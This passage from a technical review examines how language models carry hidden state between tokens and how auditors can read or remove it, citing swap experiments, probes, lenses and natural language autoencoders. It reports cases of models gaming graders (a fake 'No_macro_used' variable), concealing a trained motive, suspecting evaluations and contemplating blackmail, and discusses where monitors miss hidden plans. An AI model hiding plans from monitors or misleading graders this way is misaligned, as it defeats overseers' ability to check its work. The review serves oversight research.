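Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, ran swaps of this kind on DeepSeek V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. They used 500 pairs of questions that shared the added number but differed in the fact, with 100 dots after each question. The swap raised the other run's answer from 96th to 11th among the model's candidates. The model gave that answer in 13% of cases, and in 22% of those where the other run had been right and its own run wrong.

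Because the pairs shared the added number, this result can't show whether the model stored the age or the sum. A second test, on sums of two facts, better shows what is stored where. Brauer and colleagues used a tool that turns activations into words to find the 12 positions where the first number was easiest to read. Swapping only those positions produced 93% of the change in rank that came from swapping the whole row. Swapping the other 41 produced a small change and never made the model give the other run's answer.

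The group also tried systems of equations, where the model has to calculate the intermediate value instead of remembering it. In 409 pairs, the swap raised the other run's answer from rank 236 to rank 15. The model's answer changed in 35% of cases but became the other run's answer in only 6%, so most changes produced a wrong answer that matched neither run. The state at the dots clearly affects the answer, but it is not the only influence. The model can still read the question directly, although it attends to it less when there are dots. At one layer, attention from the answer position to the question fell from about 16% to between 3% and 4%.

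A model can also write the dots itself instead of receiving them in the prompt. Kimi K2.5, another open model, wrote a row of 25 dots when instructed to, and its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2%.

### How a swap can mislead

No text would make a model store Mozart at the question and Schubert at the dots, so the model's behaviour with a mixed cache may partly reflect that conflict. Copying only the keys or only the values takes the model even further from anything it would compute by itself. *DecodeShare* (2026) adds that results can depend on how the experimenter measures the effect, and that changing only a few directions in the activations can create an illusion of understanding without controls.

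Ding, Huang and Yang (2026), in *SCIT*, built their test around such controls. They studied small models based on GPT-2 that reason in six continuous thoughts before they answer. In one problem, Alice has 7 red and 8 blue balls and gives away 2 red ones, leaving 5 red balls and 13 in total. In a second run, 11 red balls are left. If the cache entries from the thoughts store the number of red balls left, replacing the first run's entries with the second's should make the model add 11 to the 8 blue balls and answer 19.

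In Ding and colleagues' main model, swapping just the values in two of the twelve layers made the model prefer the predicted answer in 88% to 91% of cases. Swapping only the keys had much less effect, as did using state from runs that shared only the final answer or only some of the quantities, which suggests that the values held more than a single reusable number. When they replaced the late layers' values with ones from an unrelated problem, the model chose the correct answer to its own problem only 21% of the time, so it needed this state. But when they trained three new models in a similar way, the same two layers had little effect, so a map of one model's stored state may not apply to another.

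A swap can also have an effect because later tokens read the text through stored state. Replacing the keys and values of "Mozart" with those of "Schubert" would change the answer, but only in the way that changing the question would. Ding and colleagues saw this in larger models of 8 billion parameters. Swapping state at the continuous thoughts never produced the predicted answer, while swapping state at the prompt almost always did, even before the first thought. The tests showed no sign that these models stored the new answer in the extra positions they had been given for hidden reasoning.

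A swap that has no effect doesn't prove that state is irrelevant, because the model may have a backup route. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) describes a model choosing a number when more than one choice is acceptable. A small change to its activations before the answer left the first digit at 1 but could alter the second, so the model wrote 15 in one case and 17 in the other. Since the first digit was the same in both cases, the difference had to travel in latent state. Swapping values in the affected layers accounted for about 54% of the shift, and swapping keys for about 14%. Any one of three parts of the cache was enough to restore 17, but none alone was enough to produce 15.

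An experimenter can stop later tokens from attending to chosen positions without altering the cache. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) compares this with blocking the same number of unrelated positions. The timing of the block also matters, because anything the model computed beforehand remains, so later tokens may already hold copies of the information the experimenter meant to cut off.

### Preparation or by-product

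Even a well-controlled swap doesn't show why the useful state was there. At "Fido", a model may work out that this is probably a dog's name because that helps to predict the next word. If the same information later helps to predict "dog", it is a by-product, which Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) call a breadcrumb in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*. The model could also compute something that is no use at "Fido" but will help later, which they call pre-caching.

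They separated the two by changing how models learn. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of prediction error. Write ℓ(j) for the loss at token j and θ(i) for the weights as the model uses them at token i. Ordinary training follows the sum

Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓ(j)/∂θ(i),  with j running from i to the end of the text

The terms where j is greater than i reward the computation at token i for helping with later predictions. Wu and colleagues trained what they call a myopic model without those terms, keeping only the ones where j equals i. This model can still read state from earlier tokens, but training never rewards it for preparing state for later ones. If it predicts text as well as an ordinary model, then the information computed for each token's own prediction is also enough for later predictions.

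They first built a task where by-products would not be enough. At each position, a two-layer model receives a random number x and a switch. It has to repeat x when the switch is off, and add up sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers when the switch is on. Computing ten sines at once is hard for such a small model, so it does better to calculate each sine when the number arrives, even though it doesn't need the result yet. Ordinary models learned to do this even when the switch was on only 1% of the time and about 90% of the sines were never used. Their loss, scaled by how often the switch was on, was below 0.1. Myopic models scored between 0.97 and 1.26, and always answering zero would have scored 1.26.

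On ordinary text, preparation made much less difference. These are the losses for models with the architecture of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens' state | 5.33 |

Access to earlier state lowered the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit without any reward for preparation. It did slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a text, where there was little earlier state to use, and fell behind as the text went on.

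Wu and colleagues also compared the two kinds of training on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, larger models lost more from myopic training. This comparison is less clean because the models had already had ordinary training and may have kept some of the preparation they learned from it. The training texts were also only 64 tokens long, which left little room to prepare for distant tokens. Current models are far larger than any the study tested, so it is now most useful for its distinction and its method.

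Brauer and colleagues' results look more like preparation, because after one dot the model usually only has to predict another dot, and working out Mozart's age doesn't help with that. The model may still attempt the question at every position by default, without preparing for anything in particular. But Wu and colleagues also trained models on multiplication and found evidence that using filler tokens depends on pre-caching.

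### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Using a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable features, the researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

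To test whether the model used these features, the researchers suppressed them at the line break and added a feature for "green". This changed the probability of the last word. The same change at any other token had no effect, so the model seems to have stored its candidates at the line break. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature also made the model change the words before the rhyme to suit "habit".

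In another test, the researchers added a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems and let the model write a new second line. The line ended with the added word in 70% of cases. One became "Upon the meadow's verdant green." This shows control over a whole line, but it is weaker evidence about stored state, because "meadow" and "verdant" already lead towards "green". Once the model had written them, it could have predicted the ending from those words. The tests at single positions are less open to this objection.

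A line break contains no information about rabbits, so the state there held a plan that was not in the text. A reader might still have guessed the rhyme from the carrot. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

Later work suggests that such plans are common but short. *What's the plan?* (2026) found planning circuits in other language models similar to those in Haiku. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter definition, which requires the stored representation to cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. For example, a model that plans to write "accountant" should first write "an" instead of "a". Some models passed this test in simple cases, and removing the relevant features changed their output. In rhyming couplets, models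 often identified a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's activations contained about its output before it produced any. In models trained on text from an artificial grammar, the activations mainly reflected the next few tokens. In models trained to find paths, they contained comparatively more information about later steps, which makes sense because the right first step can depend on where the path ends.

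### Making a model accept someone else's word

A prefill is part of a model's reply that a user or developer writes for it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) used prefills to test whether Claude models consult their earlier state. The model saw a sentence and had to say what word came to mind. The experimenter prefilled its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually answered that the word was an accident.

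The experimenter then ran the same conversation again, but added a pattern of activity representing "bread" at the tokens before the inserted reply. They had obtained this pattern by recording the model's activations when someone asked about bread and subtracting its average activations for other words. The text was identical, but the model now often accepted the word as its own. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect.

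Adding the pattern later, while the model read the question about its intentions, did not have a similar effect. This control rules out the simplest explanation, that activity related to bread makes a model say yes to a question about bread. The answer depended on the model's state before the word appeared. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence, in case the added pattern had overwritten it.

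These models gave false reasons for a word they had not chosen. For example, after accepting "bread", Opus 4.1 made up an explanation of why the word had come to mind. The experiment therefore shows that altered state can influence a model's statements about itself, but not that those statements describe its state reliably.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found related behaviour without adding any patterns. Given an open-ended prompt, models trained as assistants had largely settled on a topic before writing the first word, and a prefill on a different topic made their next predictions less certain. This is weaker evidence than a swap, because the text changed as well, and surprising text makes a model less certain anyway. They also found that when someone asks a model whether its reply was a prefill, the model uses a separate mechanism that operates only immediately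 before it gives its verdict.

### Changing only the cache

When Lindsey tested whether models can detect an added concept, the pattern for that concept stayed in place while the model answered. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, a fixed opening exchange and added a pattern for a concept such as "love" or "programming" only while the model built its cache. They switched the pattern off before asking the model whether anyone had injected a concept. Since the text was always the same, any difference in the answer had to come from the altered cache.

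With a plain question, the probability of "yes" barely moved, from 0.2% without an injection to 0.3% with one. The result changed when the prompt included a document explaining how information flows through the cache:

| Prompt | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| With the explanation | 0.8% | 39.9% |

A test that used only the plain question would have missed the effect. The information was present in both cases, but the model's final layers weakened it before it reached the output.

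Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked unrelated questions, to check whether altering the cache simply confuses the model and makes it more likely to say yes. Answers to plain factual questions shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect on answers to the original question. But on factual questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the injection made "yes" up to 25.8 points more likely, so some of the effect may come from general uncertainty.

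Better evidence comes from asking the model which of nine concepts the cache contained. A perfect answer would convey log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The researchers recovered 1.66 bits from a late layer using the best of 24 prompts. The model almost always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread", a pattern that noise would not produce. The 1.66 bits are tiny next to the size of the cache, but the test could not have found more than 3.17 bits whatever the cache contained.

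It is less clear that the model observes its own state, as the word "introspection" implies. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes an alternative explanation by Lederman and Mahowald, called probability matching. On this account, an injected concept makes the actual text look unlikely, and the model may notice only that something about the text is odd. This dispute matters less for oversight than for claims about self-awareness, because in either case the altered cache changed a later answer while the text stayed the same.

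### Short contents and silent thoughts

The state in these experiments carried a number, a topic, a rhyme or a concept. No experiment found a long argument passing from token to token without appearing in the text. The longest chain came from the systems of equations, where a model works out several values to reach its answer, and a standard transformer can fit that many steps into one pass through its layers. Changing one value in a short calculation with a swap doesn't show that a model could develop a strategy in its hidden state. But a decision to cheat may take no more information to store than a rhyme, so a model could plausibly carry one there until it acts.

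Lindsey's last experiment comes closest to a silent thought. Lindsey told a model to write an unrelated sentence while thinking about aquariums. As the model wrote, its activations came to resemble the pattern for "aquariums", and did so more strongly than when it was told not to think about them. In Opus 4.1, the resemblance had disappeared by the final layer, so the thought had practically no effect on the sentence. Promising the model a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as telling it to.

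A monitor reading only that sentence would have no reason to suspect aquariums, but one that also read the prompt would find the word there. The model may have kept attending to that word. Lindsey measured the activations but didn't test whether any later token used them. The experiment therefore shows that a model can hold unrelated content while it writes, but not that it can reason with that content.

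The model was also following instructions and had no incentive to hide the word. The same is true of the other experiments, in which researchers planted the concepts, supplied the dots or asked for the rhymes. The models kept information in latent state because the task or the intervention put it there. To show deliberate concealment, an experiment would need a model that had an incentive to hide something, left it out of its text, and later acted on the stored state.

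## Reading the stored state

Swapping stored state between two runs can show that it affects a later answer, but the experimenter has to guess beforehand what the state might contain. An auditor usually starts without a good guess and needs a tool that reveals the contents. The simplest tools test for a single fact, and the most ambitious describe a state in sentences. Most of these tools work on activations (the running vector at one token and one layer), and only a few use cached keys and values.

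This difference matters less than it might seem, because the model computes each key and value from the running vector with a fixed matrix. If v = xV, any weighted sum of the entries of v is also a weighted sum of the entries of x, so a simple detector that works on cached values has an equivalent on activations. The reverse doesn't always hold, because a layer can store fewer numbers than the running vector contains. In Gemma 3-4B, the running vector has 2,560 entries, while each layer stores only 1,024 numbers for the key and 1,024 for the value. A detector on activations can therefore pick up information that the layer doesn't pass on to later tokens.

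### Linear probes

A linear probe is a weighted sum of the entries of an activation, converted into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

An experimenter collects activations from examples with known labels, such as honest and dishonest answers, and fits the probe's weights w and constant b. Probes take little enough compute to run on every token. Researchers often evaluate them by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

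A probe's perfect score may be weak evidence of what the model is doing. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima used reinforcement learning to train a looped transformer with 2.3 million parameters on a task whose input sometimes leaked a way to get the reward. Probes scored an AUROC of 1.0 after every loop, but they had evidently learned to recognise the leak rather than a plan to exploit it. The loops added nothing to this, since probes on the input embeddings alone also scored 1.0. So did probes on the model before reinforcement learning, and a single bit recording whether the input contained a leak scored 0.99.

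Fatima concludes that every study of this kind should include a probe on the input as a control. The result covers one tiny model and one kind of exploit, where the evidence was in the input from the start. Some other exploits might become detectable only after several loops. The control is also useful for standard transformers, because the text determines their latent state. It shows whether a simple probe on the state finds something that an equally simple probe on the text can't.

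*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) uses a probe that depends on the cache more directly. After the user's message, the program temporarily branches the cache and adds a short instruction asking the model to classify the message as malicious or harmless. The probe reads the model's activations at the end of this instruction. The program then restores the original cache, so the user gets the same reply as without the test. The instruction takes 29 tokens and a few megabytes of memory. Information about the message reaches those tokens only through attention, so whatever the probe detects in the message must have been accessible through the cache. The method was built to catch malicious users, but a developer could use it to ask about the model's own plans.

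### Projecting a state onto the vocabulary

The logit lens applies the model's final step early. It takes the running vector from a middle layer, multiplies it by the matrix that normally scores the vocabulary, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. It needs no labels, but it assumes that middle layers use the same format as the last one.

Looped models offer a way to avoid that assumption. Huginn was trained with varying numbers of loops, so its output layers have learned to work with the state after any loop. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, used those layers to see what Huginn would answer if it stopped after each of 30 loops. They tested it on 260 multiple-choice questions, each with its four options presented in 25 orderings. One question asked how to classify starfish, given that they aren't fish. Huginn at first favoured "fish", then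 switched to "echinoderm".

Such switches occurred in 32% of cases, counting only switches where each answer led for at least three consecutive loops. The abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question 72% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. In 52% of switches, the model moved to the right answer. Its preferences took 54% more loops to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated.

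Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, had found much less in the same model. They gave Huginn short arithmetic problems and decoded its state after each of the four layers in the loop, using both the logit lens and the model's own output layers. The two methods gave very different words for the same state:

| State taken after | Logit lens | Model's own output layers |
|---|---|---|
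| First layer of the loop | Mostly digits | "answer", "clarification" |
| Fourth layer of the loop | "unity", "friendships" | Digits |

They then tested whether the model reasons in steps. In 2 × 3 + 1, a model that works in order should favour 6 before it favours 7. In 67 problems that Huginn answered correctly, both numbers rose quickly in the first few loops, without a clear delay between them. Increasing the loops from 4 to 32 raised the score on school mathematics only from 3.1% to 4.9%, while writing out the reasoning gave 24.9%.

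The two studies are compatible. Cui and Ye used the output layers to decode only the state after the fourth layer, where Lu and colleagues also found sensible tokens. This readout gives exactly what the model would output if it stopped there. But it shows only which answer currently ranks highest, so an auditor can see "fish" lose the top rank without learning why. Lu and colleagues accept that latent reasoning could exist in a form their tools can't detect, and Huginn got only 19% of their problems right, so there may have been little reasoning to find.

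Models trained with a fixed number of loops are harder to decode this way. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) separates the useful work of later loops from the distortion caused by reading a state too early. In one model, this distortion accounted for 29.9% of the apparent benefit of depth. That share fell to 5.1% after 1,000 more training steps with varying numbers of loops, but barely changed after the same amount of training with a fixed number. In Huginn, the distortion was negligible from the start. A developer could therefore make a looped model's intermediate answers readable with fairly little extra training.

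The Jacobian lens is a more careful version of the logit lens. It measures how small changes in an early state affect a later one, averaged over many texts, and uses the resulting matrix to translate the early state before projecting it onto the vocabulary. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, tried it on Huginn and on Ouro-2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times. Translating into Ouro's final state produced only punctuation for the first three loops, but translating into the state at the end of each loop produced meaningful content from the second loop on. An auditor who translated only into the final state might have concluded that the early loops did nothing.

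The lens failed because Ouro converts its state into something close to output tokens at the end of each loop, then converts it back nonlinearly. Training scored the output after every loop, and the states are readable mainly at those points. Wang and Reid found that the logit lens agreed with the model's final token choice up to 92% of the time at the ends of the first three loops, but only 71% of the time one layer before the very end. All of these experiments used activations rather than cached keys and values.

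### Decoders that answer questions

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation. The auditor inserts the activation into the oracle's input, where a token's embedding would normally go, and asks something like "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Researchers train the oracle on activations from conversations where they already know the answer, for instance because an earlier instruction determined it.

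Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained several oracles for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Simply rewording a question shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. The oracles also gave made-up answers. When one was asked about a response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, it gave an unrelated explanation about choosing memorable brand names. Some oracles that had been trained heavily to reproduce the text before an activation kept doing so instead of answering the question.

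The question can also suggest an answer. If an auditor asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may output "yes" because that is a plausible answer. The researchers trained the oracles on a small, narrow set of questions, which probably made these faults worse. Like the lenses, these oracles worked on activations, not on the cache.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' main method, the natural language autoencoder, asks no question. It consists of two models that both start as copies of the one under study:

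1. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor receives only z and tries to rebuild h.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make the rebuilt vector close to the original, and adjusts the reconstructor to rebuild more accurately.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt vector) / (average squared distance of h from the mean)

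An FVE of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always giving the average activation, and 1 means it rebuilds every vector perfectly. At first, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation as input. The researchers therefore began by training both models on Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about what a language model would be thinking at the end of a given text. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

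In one example, the method picked up state carried between tokens. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem to solve with a tool, which they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The method's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and later attended to that stored answer more than to the tool's result. A separate method for tracing causes inside the model supported this account.

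In another case, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a script. It used one anyway and added a variable called No_macro_used, set to True. The descriptions treated the variable as a trick to mislead the grader, but the model's text did not mention this.

The researchers also looked for evaluation awareness, meaning that a model suspects it is being tested. They described 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any description mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its text. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. More realistic test prompts tended to lower the rate, as one would expect if the method detected real suspicion.

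In the hardest trial, an automated auditor had to find a motive that researchers had trained into a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model did whatever it believed the system scoring its answers would favour, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and concealed that it was doing so. According to the website Noqta, auditors with the autoencoder but without access to the model's training data identified the motive in only 12% to 15% of attempts, though auditors with other tools did so in under 3%.

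Descriptions often contain false details. For example, a description produced from a text about Korean historical records might name a king the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that did not. The researchers could directly check only claims about the text, not claims about what the model believed.

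Good reconstruction doesn't show that the descriptions are true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* repeated the method on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model but started training with implausible guesses. The resulting autoencoder rebuilt activations nearly as well as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The autoencoder's two models can evidently develop a private code in which false sentences stand for real features of a vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in their own system, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction. However, that test only rules out codes that depend on exact wording. A code based on the meaning of false statements would survive both changes. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* also finds that the descriptions are mostly invented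 under the original reward, and it proposes a different reward.

Nobody in this work applied the autoencoder to cached keys and values, so its descriptions cover what one layer computed at a token, including parts that later tokens may never use.

### Scoring reasoning from the cache

A process reward model scores a partly finished solution by how likely it is to lead to the right answer. These models normally read the text from the beginning each time, but *KV-PRM* (Kuang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the cache that the language model produced while writing the solution. It adds a single token, "?", which attends to the whole cache, and switches on a small set of extra weights for that token alone. The score is the probability the model then gives to "+" rather than "−".

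They trained the extra weights on solutions to mathematics problems and used the scores to guide a search through possible solutions. The table gives accuracy in percent on competition mathematics. Search settings differed between model families, so only accuracies in the same row are comparable.

| Model writing the solutions | Guided by its own confidence | By its last hidden state | By the text | By the cache |
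|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 29.4 | Not tested | 35.6 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.9 | Not tested | 66.0 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.9 | Not tested | 68.9 | 69.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.3 | 58.3 | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 55.9 | 65.3 | 66.0 | 65.9 |

The cache and the text were about equally useful, but the cache was faster to score. For a text of 4,096 tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model took 4.6 milliseconds to score the cache and 172 milliseconds to score the text.

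Kuang and colleagues also claim to have proved that the cache contains more information than the text. Their argument is that the model produces its text from the cache, and processing can't add information. For any fact Y, such as whether the solution is correct, this gives

I(cache; Y) ≥ I(text; Y)

But the prompt and the text also determine a standard transformer's cache. If "text" includes the prompt, the same rule therefore gives

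I(text; Y) ≥ I(cache; Y)

Both can be true only if the two are equal, so the claim that the cache holds strictly more is wrong for a standard transformer when its prompt and text are both available. The paper's training procedure illustrates this, since it builds each cache by running the model on the finished text.

A second part of the proof counts the states a vector could take if each of its d components were −1, 0 or 1. A vector with 2,560 components could take 3²⁵⁶⁰ states, which is about 4,058 bits per token. Like the raw size of the cache, this far exceeds the about 17 bits that a token can add.

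The cache can still hold more usable information, because a single extra token can use the work the model has already done to interpret the text. Results with the last hidden state suggest that this work is spread over many layers. A scorer that used only the final layer's state did worse on average than one that used the cache in all nine settings compared, by up to 3.8 percentage points.

For oversight, this is good evidence that a small addition to a model can extract a judgement directly from cached keys and values. But the judgement was about whether an answer would be right, and the reasoning was also in the text. Nobody tested whether the scorer could detect something the text left out. The scorer's error also varies with the difficulty of the task. With Qwen3-4B, steps on very hard problems scored 0.41 on average when the true chance of success was 0.18, and steps on easy ones scored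 0.71 when the true chance was 0.92. An alarm threshold that worked on one task might therefore fail on another.

### Storing, sampling and testing

An auditor can save latent state while the model runs or recompute it later. For a standard transformer, recomputing is usually better because the text takes much less storage than the state. The 80-layer model discussed earlier adds about 328 kilobytes to its cache per token, so a record of 10,000 tokens would take 3.3 gigabytes, while the text takes a few tens of kilobytes. *Depth-recurrent LM probe artifacts* reports that the saved states from one study of a looped model came to 271 gigabytes, including 109 gigabytes of duplicates, and took hours to produce on a graphics processor.

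Saving the state makes more sense for designs where one parallel pass over the text doesn't restore it. If loops share slots, the program also has to copy the state before a later loop overwrites it. For live monitoring, Kuang and colleagues recommend scoring a cache as soon as the model finishes writing, before the program deletes it to free memory. Only the company running the model can do this, because customers never receive the cache.

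An auditor's findings can depend on which layer the autoencoder reads. In the trial with the hidden motive, descriptions from an autoencoder just before the middle of the model mentioned the scoring system. Descriptions from one two-thirds of the way up mentioned some of the model's odd habits but not the motive behind them. The public autoencoders on Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) each cover a single layer, 41 in Gemma 27B and 53 in Llama 70B, both about two-thirds of the way up.

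Tools that use the cache can cover many layers. *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (2026), which predicts one model's cache from another's, found that different layers contributed complementary information. It also removed the rotation that encodes position, which is applied to keys but not to values. An auditor comparing keys from different places in a text would want to do the same, so that a difference in position doesn't look like a difference in content.

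Covering every token is harder with expensive tools. The autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and its makers consider it impractical for more than about 10,000 tokens. Random sampling easily misses something brief. If a suspicious thought is detectable at 20 of 4,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 misses it with a probability of about

(1 − 20/4,000)⁵⁰ = 0.78

In one test, Opus 4.6 had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer. The model sometimes wrote that the situation might be a test, but descriptions of 50 sampled tokens revealed this less often than reading the text did. Sampling wasn't the only problem, since descriptions of tokens right next to the remark didn't mention a test either. It may help to sample places where models tend to gather information, such as line breaks or the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where mentions of the hidden motive were most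 common.

Before relying on a tool, an auditor should test it on planted content and count how often it misses. But planted content may not behave like content the model computes itself. When Huginn had computed something itself, Wang and Reid could redirect it into different words in 98% of trials, but when they added a concept from outside, the model named it in none of 97 trials. Training a model to have a secret, as with the hidden motive, gives a more realistic test than adding a vector. The auditor should also run the tool on the input alone and on a version of the model without the secret, as Fatima did, to check that the tool responds to the secret and not to something in the prompt.

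### The privacy cost of keeping caches

Security researchers have used several methods to reconstruct what users typed from the keys and values in a saved cache. An attacker can work backwards through the model's matrices, run candidate words through the model and keep those that match the stored values, or load the cache into the model and ask it to repeat the conversation. Scrambling the cache with a secret, reversible matrix prevented this kind of reconstruction with almost no loss of accuracy.

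Even someone who never obtains the cache may learn from it. To save computation, companies often reuse one customer's cache for another customer whose prompt starts with the same text. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) shows that a customer can exploit this to find out whether someone else has submitted a particular text. The attack's advantage was about 0.98, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is certainty. Sharing only material that a detector classifies as harmless doesn't fully solve the problem, because the choice of a harmless document can reveal what a user asked about.

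Recomputing states on demand avoids creating a second sensitive archive, but the company still has to keep the text. If it deletes the text and keeps the cached states, it hasn't deleted the user's data. An auditor could use the cached states to check a model's past behaviour, so access to them needs the same restrictions as access to conversations.

### When a reader finds nothing

An auditor using one of these tools could miss a hidden plan because it is in another layer, at a token outside the sample, or in a form the tool can't translate. The Jacobian lens, for example, returned punctuation for states that had meaningful content. Autoencoders leave 20% to 40% of the variance in activations unexplained, and a decision to cheat might take up only a tiny part of that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model may hold some information it can't put into words, such as the trigger for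 a planted backdoor.

How reassuring a negative result is depends on how often the tool finds plans that do exist. If it finds them 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm, an auditor who started with a 10% suspicion would have, after finding nothing,

(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) = 8.6%

If the detection rate were 95%, the same result would reduce the suspicion to about 0.6%. Repeating the audit reduces it less than multiplying these figures would suggest, because a tool applied to the wrong layer will miss the plan every time.

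## Removing or narrowing the channel

Since an auditor's tools may miss a hidden plan, a developer may prefer to change the system so that it carries less hidden state between tokens. The National Computer Security Center's guide describes three responses to a known covert channel: eliminating it, limiting its rate, and auditing its use to deter people from exploiting it.

Eliminating a covert channel means changing the system's design. If two processes share a pool of memory, one that holds secrets can send a bit by using up the pool or leaving room in it, and the other can read the bit by requesting memory and seeing whether the request fails. Giving each security level its own fixed share removes the channel but wastes memory, because one share may go unused while another runs out.

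Limiting the rate of a covert channel leaves the channel in place. Many operating systems number new processes in order, so a receiver can start two processes and check whether their numbers are consecutive. If they aren't, the sender has started one in between. This channel can carry 10 to 500 bits per second. If the system assigns unused numbers at random, the rate drops to almost nothing, with hardly any slowdown.

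Auditing leaves the channel open but records its use. In the UNIX directory channel, every failed attempt to delete a non-empty directory can leave an error in the log, and the risk of being caught may deter a spy. Successful calls are harder to interpret because ordinary programs make them too. An auditor also can't read the message from the log if the sender encrypted it. For a language model, the counterpart of an audit is decoding the stored state, but it is unclear whether that would deter a model.

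The guide requires vendors to measure a channel again after treating it, because the original figure may have been only an estimate. The same applies to every method below.

### Re-encoding the same text

The most obvious way to remove latent state is re-encoding, in which a program discards the cache and recomputes it from the visible text.

In a standard transformer, deleting the cache and re-encoding the text doesn't remove hidden state computed from that text, because the text determines the cache. In the three-layer model, layer 1 may have identified "Fido" as probably a dog's name. Deleting the cache erases that result, but re-encoding the text restores it, along with any plan the model had formed at that token. The extra pass over the text changes only the rounding errors. Re-encoding does remove state that never came from the text, such as a cache received from another agent or the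 concepts that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues planted in their model's cache.

In a model with latent feedback, by contrast, one ordinary pass over the text leaves out the feedback. Layer 1 at "is" then receives only the embedding of "is", without h₃ of "Fido". The pass loses any information the model had computed through the feedback, unless that information had already affected the choice of words.

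The feedback starts again when the model resumes writing, so keeping the hidden chain short takes regular resets. In the 100-layer model discussed earlier, resetting every 100 tokens would cut the longest hidden chain in a 1,000-token answer from about 8.6 million operations to roughly 860,000. At each reset, the program has to reread the prompt and everything written so far. Over the whole answer, that adds 4,500 tokens plus nine readings of the prompt. Models process existing text much faster than they generate new text, so the extra computation may be acceptable.

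A developer could also leave the feedback off altogether. Wang and colleagues compared three instruction-tuned models with and without feedback on four benchmarks. Feedback raised the score in 11 of the 12 cases, and the average gain over all 12 was 1.7 percentage points, so switching it off would lower scores by roughly that much. They didn't test regular resets, but their training included texts that switch from ordinary input to feedback at a random point, so the model should handle a reset.

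The program must use an ordinary pass, because the three passes with feedback that Wang and colleagues use to rebuild a cache would restore most of what a reset is meant to remove. The accuracy of their method also suggests that the model made little use of the long hidden chains its design allows on those four mathematics solutions. If three passes can rebuild a state, then computing it takes at most three trips through the layers, however long the original chain was. The remaining error of about 1% could still hide a small signal.

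An experimenter can check that a reset works by altering the fed-back vector in one of two runs and forcing both to produce the same text. The runs' caches will differ before the reset and should match afterwards, apart from rounding error.

### Restarting from a written summary

A restart removes more than re-encoding does because it also discards most of the text. The model continues from the question and a short written record of its progress, or from the record alone.

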